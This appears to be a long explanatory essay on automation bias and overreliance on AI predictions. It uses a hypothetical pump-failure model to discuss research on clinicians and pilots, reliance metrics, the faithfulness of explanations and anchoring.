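# Explaining AI Predictions to Operators: Automation Bias, Mental Shortcuts and Partial Explanation

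## What is automation bias, and what counts as explaining a prediction?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and give too little weight to other evidence. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1990s while studying pilots in computerised cockpits. Researchers have since documented it among radiologists, pathologists, medical students and military operators. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

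Many of these systems now contain machine-learned models, which apply patterns from past cases to new ones. Often neither the users nor the makers of a model can fully say why it gave a particular output. Whether an explanation reduces blind reliance depends a good deal on what "explanation" means, since the word covers several different things.

### From the model to the decision

Suppose a chemical plant depends on one large cooling-water pump. Sensors record its vibration, bearing temperature, discharge pressure and motor current. Every ten minutes, a model uses these readings to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the pump will fail within 24 hours. An operator in the control room must decide whether to shut the pump down. Stopping a healthy pump loses a day's production, but running a failing one can wreck both the pump and the equipment it cools.

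The process from prediction to action has four steps. First, the model produces a prediction, say 0.83. Software then compares this number with a threshold that an engineer chose, perhaps 0.7, and lights a red panel that reads "failure likely within 24 hours". This display loses much of the information in the prediction, since 0.71 and 0.99 light the same panel. Next, the operator may check the prediction. The time and effort this takes is the verification cost. Looking at the vibration trend on the neighbouring screen takes ten seconds, while sending a technician out with a handheld sensor takes forty minutes. Finally, the operator decides whether to act, for example by switching the machine off.

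The red panel gives a prediction. If it read "shut down pump", it would be giving a recommendation, which tells the operator what to do. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) draws on a 2010 review by the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that bias tends to increase when an aid gives specific instructions instead of only supporting the user's own analysis.

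### Two kinds of error

The classic definition of automation bias comes from a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. They defined it as the errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, which here means relying on the machine's signal instead of checking other information carefully.

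Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output. Suppose a faulty current sensor causes the model to light the red panel, although the pump's vibration trend is flat and its bearing temperature is normal. The operator shuts the pump down without opening the trend screen. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the panel stays dark while vibration climbs steadily for six hours, in plain view on the neighbouring screen. The operator assumes the dark panel means the pump is fine, and the pump seizes. Omission errors are harder to notice as they occur, because nothing happens at the moment of the mistake.

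Commission errors drew attention first. In a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, Mosier and others simulated an engine fire for pilots. Three quarters of the pilots using an automated checklist followed its wrong advice to shut down the good engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist who shut it down.

People miss things without automation too, so omission errors alone don't show that automation is the cause. Skitka tested whether it was in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. She had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that called out events but stayed silent on 6 of the 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, although both groups had the same gauges. The aid itself had therefore made people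 miss things. But it had also improved their overall performance, to about 89 correct responses from 84, so people seldom want to solve the problem by removing the aid.

Under this definition, an operator who follows a wrong prediction shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that evidence should count as within reach if someone with the expertise the job requires could, with proper effort, have recognised that it contradicted the system. If the vibration log is in another building and takes two hours to obtain, an operator who shuts down a healthy pump because of a wrong prediction has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

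They take this condition quite far. Reports on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate lists of targets, describe analysts who approved targets after a few seconds each. Some commentators have called this automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that, to the extent the analysts had no reasonable time to verify, the resulting deaths count as wrongful or malicious use of the system, not as operator bias. The condition puts responsibility where it belongs in such cases, but it also means that the harder a system makes checking, the fewer of the resulting errors count as automation bias. It therefore helps to have a broader word, overreliance, to describe following the system when it is wrong, whatever the cause.

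### Complacency, trust and the opposite mistake

The closest concept to automation bias is complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey treat as poorer detection of a system's malfunctions when automation is running than when people do the work by hand. Complacency concerns monitoring, whereas automation bias concerns decisions. An operator who stops opening the trend screen after three quiet weeks has become complacent even if nothing goes wrong, but makes an omission error only when vibration climbs and they miss it. In practice the two overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both to too much trust in the machine. Neither requires a distracted operator. Early work tied automation bias to doing several tasks at the same time, but a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, such as reading a computer-interpreted heart trace.

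Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things from someone else's actions, and notes that its relationship with reliance is not linear. People may even rely on a system they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted the reliability of software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Similarly, an operator at the plant may think the pump model is poor but still act on its alarms, knowing that an ignored alarm in the log will look bad if the pump fails. Better information about the model would not change that operator's behaviour, though a different rule about blame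 might.

The opposite mistake is to reject the system when it is right. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called this disuse and set it against misuse, their word for overreliance. More recent work uses the name algorithm aversion, after experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) in which people who had seen an algorithm err turned away from it even though it outperformed them. The pump operator's possible responses to a prediction then look like this:

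| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Operator rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teams, places aversion and automation bias at two ends of a spectrum and describes automation bias as often the more dangerous of the two. That seems too general. In the pump example, following a false alarm loses a day's production, while rejecting a true one may destroy the equipment. Which mistake is worse depends on what each costs and how often the model errs in each direction. A measure that only makes operators more sceptical may therefore not help, since they may follow fewer false alarms but reject more true ones.

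The table also doesn't show how hard automation bias is to measure. An operator who follows a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake alone. To isolate the system's influence, researchers can ask for a judgement before showing the output, then count the cases in which a wrong output led someone to abandon a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, calls these cases negative consultations.

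### Not looking, and looking but deferring

The operator who shut down the healthy pump never opened the trend screen. Suppose another operator opens it, sees flat vibration and a normal bearing, and judges the pump sound, but shuts it down anyway, assuming the model has detected something people cannot. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first operator's conduct weak automation bias and the second's strong automation bias. They regard weak bias as negligence. Strong bias is deference, because the person has the contrary evidence but gives the model's prediction more weight.

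For weak bias they cite an experiment by Lyell and others (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated system. The students made more errors when the software gave wrong advice than when it gave none, partly because they looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong.

Strong bias is more contested. Skitka tested something very close to it in the same NASA report. She asked 70 students to imagine themselves as pilots whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. She told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures over 18 choices. On a scale from −1, always siding with the gauges, to +1, always siding with the computer, the average was 0.01. The students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people commit commission errors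 because they fail to look, rather than because they look and then discount what they see.

Her result deserves some weight, but it has limits. She gave the students the contrary reading and a reliability figure for both sources, which few control rooms provide. The students also fell into two clusters, one favouring the gauges and the other the computer, which the average does not show.

In another of the report's scenarios, set in a nuclear plant, one source indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed and the other indicated that all was well. The 61 students tended to side with whichever source indicated a shutdown, at an average of +0.36 when that was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. Some of what looks like deference to a machine may therefore be a preference for acting over doing nothing. The same preference could matter for the pump, since the red panel suggests that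 action is needed and the flat vibration trend does not.

Later experiments do show people deferring against their own assessment. Rosbach and others (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. This improved the answer 29 times and made a correct answer wrong 38 times. Klingbeil and others (2024) used a game in which players had to predict from a stranger's record whether that stranger would cooperate. Among players who had privately concluded that the stranger very likely would not, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as AI-generated. The same advice had no significant effect when it was attributed to a human expert. During the 2003 invasion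 of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Investigators found that the operators had acted on the system's threat classification although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

A reviewer of Jovchevski and colleagues' paper objected that a person who is unsure and knows the system to be good may be rational to defer to it. The researchers reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, however confident the user feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but a scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with such incomes, but ignores this specific reason for doubt and defers because the system has usually been right.

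The reply works for the loan officer. It works less well for the pathologists, who had no such reason as far as the account shows. But one bad outcome does not show that deferring was a bad policy. Showing that requires counting outcomes over many cases, and chance could easily produce a margin of 38 losses to 29 gains. So strong bias is real, in that people do override their own correct judgements, but it is unclear how much of it is irrational or how often it occurs compared with weak bias. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey noted how little evidence there was on whether people who make these errors misjudge the contrary information or never properly take it in.

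The answer matters for design because an operator who does not open the trend screen needs a reason to open it or an easier way to see what is on it. Showing the trend again may not change anything for an operator who has already seen it and deferred.

### Why nobody can fully explain many models

Often nobody can give that second operator the model's reasons, because nobody knows them. A modern model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the model on thousands of past cases and changes the parameters slightly each time so that the output moves closer to what really happened. No engineer writes a rule about worn bearings. Whatever the model has learned about them is spread across a great many parameters, most of which also play a part in everything else it does, so an engineer can print out every parameter and still not know why the model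 made a prediction.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output in general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots, which have billions or trillions of parameters. Techniques for tracing this require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when misused. A pump model would be far smaller, but if it is a neural network, its knowledge is spread across its parameters in much the same way.

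Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer these computations, has had real but partial success. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an analysis may find one internal pathway that contributes to an output without showing whether others also contribute, and the effort required grows steeply with model size. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) similarly concludes that researchers can identify, test and modify some mechanisms, but that the field is still far from a complete science of what happens inside a model.

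Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies usually limit what they share about their training data, sometimes for legitimate commercial reasons. A vendor that sells a plant its pump model may likewise withhold information it could give the operator.

### Several things called an explanation

An operator who asks why the panel lit up tonight may want an explanation of that prediction or of the whole system. A single prediction is often explained with a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. Vibration might get 0.41 and bearing temperature 0.12. An explanation of the whole system covers what the model generally responds to, which pumps were in its training data, and where it tends to fail. An operator can have either explanation without the other. For example, a full set of scores for tonight's alarm will not show that the training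 data contained no pumps of this make.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models can be read directly. If the pump system consisted of a single rule, "predict failure when vibration exceeds 7 mm per second for half an hour and the bearing is above 85 degrees", then that rule would be the complete explanation. For an opaque model, engineers have to add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction. LIME, a widely used method, varies the inputs around one case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the pattern. The operator then reads that formula, which may not resemble what the model does.

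Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) lists LIME among the methods whose explanations are often plausible but not faithful. It also repeats Lipton's (2018) warning that developers can end up tuning post hoc explanations to please readers and so hide a flawed decision process.

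Suppose the pump model has learned that pumps with a certain old type of sensor tend to fail, and it raises tonight's alarm mainly for that reason. The explanation "rising bearing wear" would satisfy any operator, but it would be false. "Sensor type B" would sound absurd, but it would be faithful and far more useful, because the operator would learn from it that the alarm has little to do with the state of the pump. A faithful explanation does not make the prediction right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point about language models, which can explain a wrong answer faithfully or make it sound convincing, and it links convincing explanations to automation bias.

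The distinction is harder to keep in mind when a system writes its explanations in fluent prose. If the vendor added a language model to the pump system to write a paragraph under each alarm, the paragraph would probably read like an engineer's reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that even when a language model writes out the steps to its own answer, those steps may be a valid way to reach the answer but not the way the model computed it, and may omit factors that influenced the result. In the plant, the explanation would be even further removed from the computation, because a different model would have made the prediction.

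People can check whether an explanation is faithful, but only up to a point. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation. It cites Adebayo and others (2018), who found that some methods gave the same explanation even after the researchers replaced the model's parameters with random numbers, so those methods could not have been explaining the model. A more everyday test is to take the alarm attributed to vibration, set the vibration reading back to normal, and run the model again. If the output stays at 0.83, the attribution looks wrong. But bearing temperature may have given the same warning and kept the output up by itself, in which case vibration did matter and the test missed it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the general problem. Nobody can observe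 the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

Strictly, full explainability requires an account that includes everything that affected the output, matches the computation that took place, holds for every input the system may meet, and is short enough for the operator to follow before the decision is due. These demands conflict for a large model, because the only complete account available today is the list of parameters, which is too long for an operator to follow in time. A model that is simply a short, readable rule can meet all four. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes building such transparency into more capable models without losing much performance as still a hope for future work.

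The readable rule shows the operator exactly why the panel lit, but even with it, somebody still has to look at the pump to find out whether the vibration sensor has come loose from its mounting.

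## How often do people follow a wrong prediction?

How often operators follow a model's predictions doesn't by itself show whether they depend on it too much. Suppose a plant manager goes through the alarm log and finds that operators followed the pump model's predictions 91% of the time. They may have checked every alarm and found that the model was usually right, or they may never have checked anything. To tell which, the manager needs to know whether each prediction was right and what the operator would have decided without it.

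Researchers often don't know what a person thought before seeing the model's prediction. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under what influence* that several common measures of reliance actually measure agreement, because they ignore the person's first answer. An operator who decided to stop the pump before seeing the model's warning agrees with the model but has not relied on it.

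Even when a prediction is wrong, agreeing with it doesn't prove that a person followed it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation in which trainee radiologists read breast images, counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, including any mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI.

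### Counting what the prediction changed

The usual solution is to record people's answers before and after they see the prediction, as Rosbach and colleagues did with the pathologists. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them worked this way. With both answers on record, researchers can calculate two rates:

- The overreliance rate covers cases in which the first answer was right and the prediction was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person ended up with a wrong answer.
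- The underreliance rate covers cases in which the first answer was wrong and the prediction was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person still ended up with a wrong answer.

Some papers report success rates instead. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) call 1 minus the overreliance rate "relative self-reliance", and 1 minus the underreliance rate "relative AI reliance".

Suppose the plant tests two operators on records of 100 past situations, and it knows whether the pump failed within 24 hours in each one. Each operator judges whether the pump will fail, sees the model's prediction, and judges again. Each operator's first judgment is right 70 times, and the model is right 80 times.

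| First judgement | Model's prediction | Cases | Operator A right at the end | Operator B right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 79 | 89 |

Operator A gave up 6 of 10 right answers when the model was wrong, an overreliance rate of 60%. A kept 5 of 20 wrong answers when the model was right, an underreliance rate of 25%. Operator B's overreliance rate is 10% and underreliance rate is 0%. B's final answers are much more accurate than the model's, while A would have been slightly more accurate by copying the model every time.

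Agreement with the model does not reflect any of this. Both operators' final answers match the model's in 91 cases (60 + 15 + 6 + 10 for A and 60 + 20 + 1 + 10 for B). The switch fraction, another common measure, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the model's answer. It is also the same for both operators, at 21 out of 30.

The two rates also show where the benefit of a model comes from:

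gain in right answers = (cases where only the model was right) × (1 − underreliance rate) − (cases where only the person was right) × (overreliance rate)

For Operator A this gives 20 × 0.75 − 10 × 0.6 = 9, which is the rise from 70 to 79. With a worse model, the same habits would do harm. If the model alone had been right in 10 cases and A alone in 20, A would have lost 4.5 right answers on average.

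Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an older definition, which counts every wrong final answer after a wrong prediction as overreliance, whatever the person thought at first. By that definition, Operator B overrelied in 11 of 20 cases, or 55%, instead of 10%. Anyone comparing overreliance rates from two papers therefore has to check the denominator of each rate.

The narrower definition is incomplete too, because it leaves out the ten cases in which the operator and the model were both wrong from the start. The model may have done harm in those cases as well, since an operator who was about to recheck the vibration trend may stop when the panel shows the same answer. Asking operators for a first answer also changes the task, because in a real control room the panel often lights up before they have formed a view. People who have committed to an answer may also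 defend it more than they otherwise would.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how much advice changes a person's estimate. The weight of advice is the distance from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. If an operator puts the chance of a pump failure at 20%, sees the model's prediction of 80%, and settles on 50%, the weight is 30/60, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. Researchers measure a similar shift in studies of anchoring, in which the first number a person sees influences their estimate. But moving to 50% helps only if the pump is failing, so researchers must also check the advice against the truth.

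Campagner and colleagues propose an influence index, which is the AI's agreement with people's final answers minus its agreement with their first answers. If agreement is measured as a simple percentage, both of our operators would score 0.91 − 0.70 = 0.21, so the index shows how much the AI changed people's answers but not whether it improved them. The researchers use separate scores for that, and applied all the scores to four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement reached 81%, yet the highest influence index was 0.27, for X-rays. In the MRI study, the odds that clinicians kept a wrong answer despite a correct suggestion were about seven times the odds that they accepted the correction. Agreement can therefore be high even when the AI has little influence on clinicians' answers.

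### Experiments with wrong output

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a flight experiment with 80 students. It compared students with and without an automated aid, which gives a baseline for the group but not for each person, because it did not ask each student for two answers. The aid stayed silent on some events and gave some wrong instructions. Students followed the wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although the gauges, which were always accurate, contradicted them.

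Professionals, like those students, can miss things that an aid fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. They examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large.

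The best-known figures on how often people follow wrong suggestions come from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

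Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

The inexperienced group's accuracy was 79.7% with right suggestions, 60 percentage points higher than with wrong ones. Right suggestions presumably raised their accuracy and wrong ones lowered it, but the two effects can't be separated because nobody in the experiment read the images without suggestions. If the group would have scored 60% alone, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points, which would still be a very large effect.

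A Swedish experiment on ear infections recorded people's own answers before showing them any predictions. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary-care doctors and medical students. For each one, participants had 30 seconds to choose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with made-up probabilities that they believed came from an AI. The highest probability was on the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and on a wrong one for 3.

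Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three photographs with wrong suggestions it fell from 41% to 25%. The overreliance rate, calculated from the published counts, was 54%. Participants answered correctly and then saw a wrong suggestion 322 times, and their final answer was wrong in 174 of those cases. The older definition also counts people who were wrong both times, which would raise the rate to 75%.

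Some of those 174 changes probably had nothing to do with the suggestion. Even when a participant's first answer and the suggestion were both right, the participant switched to a wrong answer 9% of the time. People are inconsistent when they judge a difficult image twice, and the three photographs with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest. Participants had got only 41% of them right alone, compared with 67% of the others. So 54% is probably a somewhat high estimate of the suggestions' effect.

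Participants also rejected many correct suggestions. By the same counts, they stayed wrong in 746 of the 1,530 cases (49%) in which the suggestion could have corrected them. This figure is less reliable because the counts imply 78% accuracy on photographs with right suggestions, whereas Hedman and colleagues report 83% elsewhere in the paper. The real underreliance rate may therefore be lower. The counts for wrong suggestions do match the reported accuracy.

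Doctors may behave differently when they can choose whether to consult the system. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional medical resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the chatbot's unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

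Three other physicians, who did not know the participants' groups, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the group with planted errors.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound recommendations. If the planted errors did harm only in the other three, the loss in those cases was roughly twice the average loss. But the trial had no group working without the chatbot, so it does not show that the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

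These five experiments measured different things, so their results cannot be averaged into one rate. Only the flight and otitis experiments come close to measuring how often people followed a wrong output despite having better information themselves, and in both the share was more than half. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

### Does experience protect people?

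The radiologists' results suggest that experience in a task helps people resist wrong predictions. Very experienced radiologists were about 37 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right, compared with 60 points for inexperienced ones. That study had no readings without AI for comparison, but a smaller one did. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery), once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings pointed to harmless features.

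On the scans with false markings, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when working alone and 7 when working with the AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The false markings seem not to have influenced the very experienced readers at all, but the nine readers were divided among three groups, so the habits of one or two experts could explain this.

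The ear study is less encouraging, because accuracy fell even among the most experienced physicians, those with at least 11 years of practice. On the three photographs with wrong suggestions, their accuracy dropped from 56% to 36%, slightly more in percentage points than the medical students' drop from 35% to 17%. These figures contradict Hedman and colleagues' statement that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced group.

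The claim seems to rest on the study's automation bias score, which is roughly the number of right answers people abandoned after a wrong suggestion divided by the number they kept. Hedman and colleagues treat only scores above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, and the most experienced group scored 0.9. But that score means this group gave up nine right answers for every ten they kept, which is nearly half of their right answers. The students scored 1.4, so they gave up almost 60% of theirs.

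The experts were only slightly harder to mislead than the students. Their main advantage was that they started with more right answers and kept some of them. Years in practice may also be a poor measure of skill at this task, as Hedman and colleagues acknowledge. A family doctor can work for a decade without becoming good at judging eardrums. The same could be true of a control-room operator with 20 years at the plant who has seen only two pumps fail.

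In their review, Raees and Papangelis report the related finding that people who lack expertise rely on AI more, especially as the task gets harder. This makes sense, because someone with little idea of the answer has little basis for questioning the suggestion. Deferring may even be the best policy for them if the system is usually right, but it means they also follow the system when it is wrong.

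In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how knowledge of AI, as distinct from knowledge of the task, affects automation bias. A representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a decision aid, described as either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

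Horowitz and Kahn's study does not establish that an employer's short introductory course on AI could take staff from wariness to overconfidence. The study didn't teach participants about AI. It compared people who already differed in their knowledge of it, and who probably differed in education and occupation too. Participants were members of the public with no training in identifying aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn found that the difficulty of the task also mattered, as did whether they described the aid as highly competent or still in testing.

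The Pakistani trial is closer to a test of training, because all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The planted errors still lowered their scores. But as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. We therefore can't tell whether the course prevented a larger drop.

### From planted errors to working systems

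In each of these experiments, researchers decided where the system would go wrong. They need to do this because a good system might make only a handful of errors in a day of testing. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review also used a simulated AI. But a real model's mistakes usually follow a pattern. The pump model might fail mostly on one make of pump, or after a sensor has been replaced, and operators who use it for a year could learn to be suspicious in those situations. Participants can't learn that from 12 errors that researchers have scattered through 40 images.

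The planted errors were also frequent. They affected 30% of the main set of mammograms, 14% of the eardrum photographs, and half of the cases for the physicians in the group with altered recommendations. The total harm from overreliance depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the overreliance rate is 54% and the operator, working alone, would have been right whenever the pump model is wrong. If the model is wrong in 2 of every 100 predictions, overreliance causes about one wrong decision per 100. If the model is wrong in 30, overreliance causes about 16.

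When errors are rare, operators may see the model succeed for months and become less inclined to check it, so the overreliance rate could be higher in the plant than in the laboratory. Participants in these experiments also knew that their answers had no real consequences. A radiologist with a real patient may check predictions more carefully, or may have less time to check them.

A study with many participants can still provide little evidence if it tests only a few wrong predictions. Hedman and colleagues had 259 participants, but all their findings about wrong suggestions come from three photographs, and three others might have given quite different results. The physicians in Pakistan each saw only three flawed recommendations. Most of the wider literature also does not test professionals. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, often on tasks the participants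 had no reason to care about.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary medical practice, found no sign that doctors were copying an AI. It compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A computer program could tell the two sets of notes apart only slightly better than chance, and the groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the doctors were still writing their own assessments. It does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, because a few copied mistakes among many ordinary notes would be hard to detect this way.

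Experiments built around planted errors tend to draw attention away from the benefit of following a system when it is right. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which software pointed out suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. The software raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. An operator who decided to distrust every prediction after reading about the mammogram experiment would give up such gains.

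However, access to a good system does not always improve people's performance. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or rejected good answers that conflicted with their first impressions, but the trial did not measure why they gained so little.

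MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 105,000 women, is the largest test of the balance between gains and losses from AI support. It compared standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, with AI-supported reading. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

MASAI did not report how often radiologists followed the AI when it was wrong, but it did count the cancers found between screenings. If radiologists had overlooked many more cancers because the AI did not flag them, some of those cancers should have appeared in this count. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that may be due to chance. This result is compatible with that of the ten British readers, who did much worse on the cancers their AI had missed, because radiologists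 can overlook more of the cancers that an AI misses and still find more cancers overall if the AI misses few.

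## Which mental shortcuts does a prediction set off?

Suppose the red panel lights up and the operator shuts down a healthy pump. This mistake is called automation bias, but the term doesn't explain why the operator made it. The operator may have started from the model's number and adjusted too little, or looked only for signs of a failing pump. They may have assumed that a computer is objective, wanted to avoid the work of checking, or remembered how well the model did in its first week. They may also have wanted a decision that would be easy to defend afterwards. Researchers have proposed all of these explanations, and the alarm log can't show which is right because the entry would be the same in each case.

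The explanations differ in what would have changed the operator's decision:

| Proposed cause | What the operator does | What should change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Starts from the model's answer and adjusts too little | Hiding the number, even one that the operator knows is meaningless |
| Confirmation | Looks for evidence that fits the answer | Seeing evidence that someone else selected |
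| Belief in machines | Assumes that a computer is accurate and objective | Hearing that the same prediction came from a person |
| Saving effort | Skips the check | Making the check quicker |
| First impressions | Judges the model by its early record | Meeting the model's errors in a different order |
| Shifting responsibility | Takes the action that is easier to defend | Changing who gets the blame |

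Counting how often people follow wrong predictions isn't enough to distinguish these causes. An experiment also has to vary one cause while holding the others constant, and few do.

### Anchoring

In 1974 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed that people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even when the number is irrelevant. They proposed that people start from the number, adjust away from it, and stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop too soon. An operator who sees 0.83 might adjust down to 0.6, but might have adjusted up to only 0.2 if they had started from the pump's maintenance record.

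Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, turned this into a formula. A rational operator would use Bayes' rule to combine how likely a failure seemed beforehand, what the gauges show, and what the model predicts. The researchers gave each of these an exponent that represents bias:

odds of failure = (prior odds)^γ × (evidence ratio)^α × (prediction ratio)^β

The evidence ratio is how likely the gauge readings would be if the pump were failing, divided by how likely they would be if it were healthy. The prediction ratio is calculated the same way for the model's output. When all three exponents are 1, the formula is ordinary Bayes' rule. Anchoring means β is above 1, so the operator gives the prediction too much weight. Confirmation bias means γ is above 1, so the operator gives their earlier belief too much weight.

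Suppose the prior odds of failure are 1 to 8. The flat vibration trend is four times as likely in a healthy pump as in a failing one, and the alarm is 16 times as likely in a failing pump as in a healthy one. The rational odds are 1/8 × 1/4 × 16 = 1/2, or a one-in-three chance of failure. If β is 1.5, the alarm counts as 64 instead of 16, the odds become 2 to 1, and the operator concludes that the pump will probably fail. If γ is 2 and the other exponents are 1, the odds drop to 1 to 16 and the operator dismisses the alarm.

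The formula also shows why anchoring is hard to isolate. β measures only how much weight an operator gave the prediction, so a high β is equally consistent with anchoring and with a belief that computers are never wrong.

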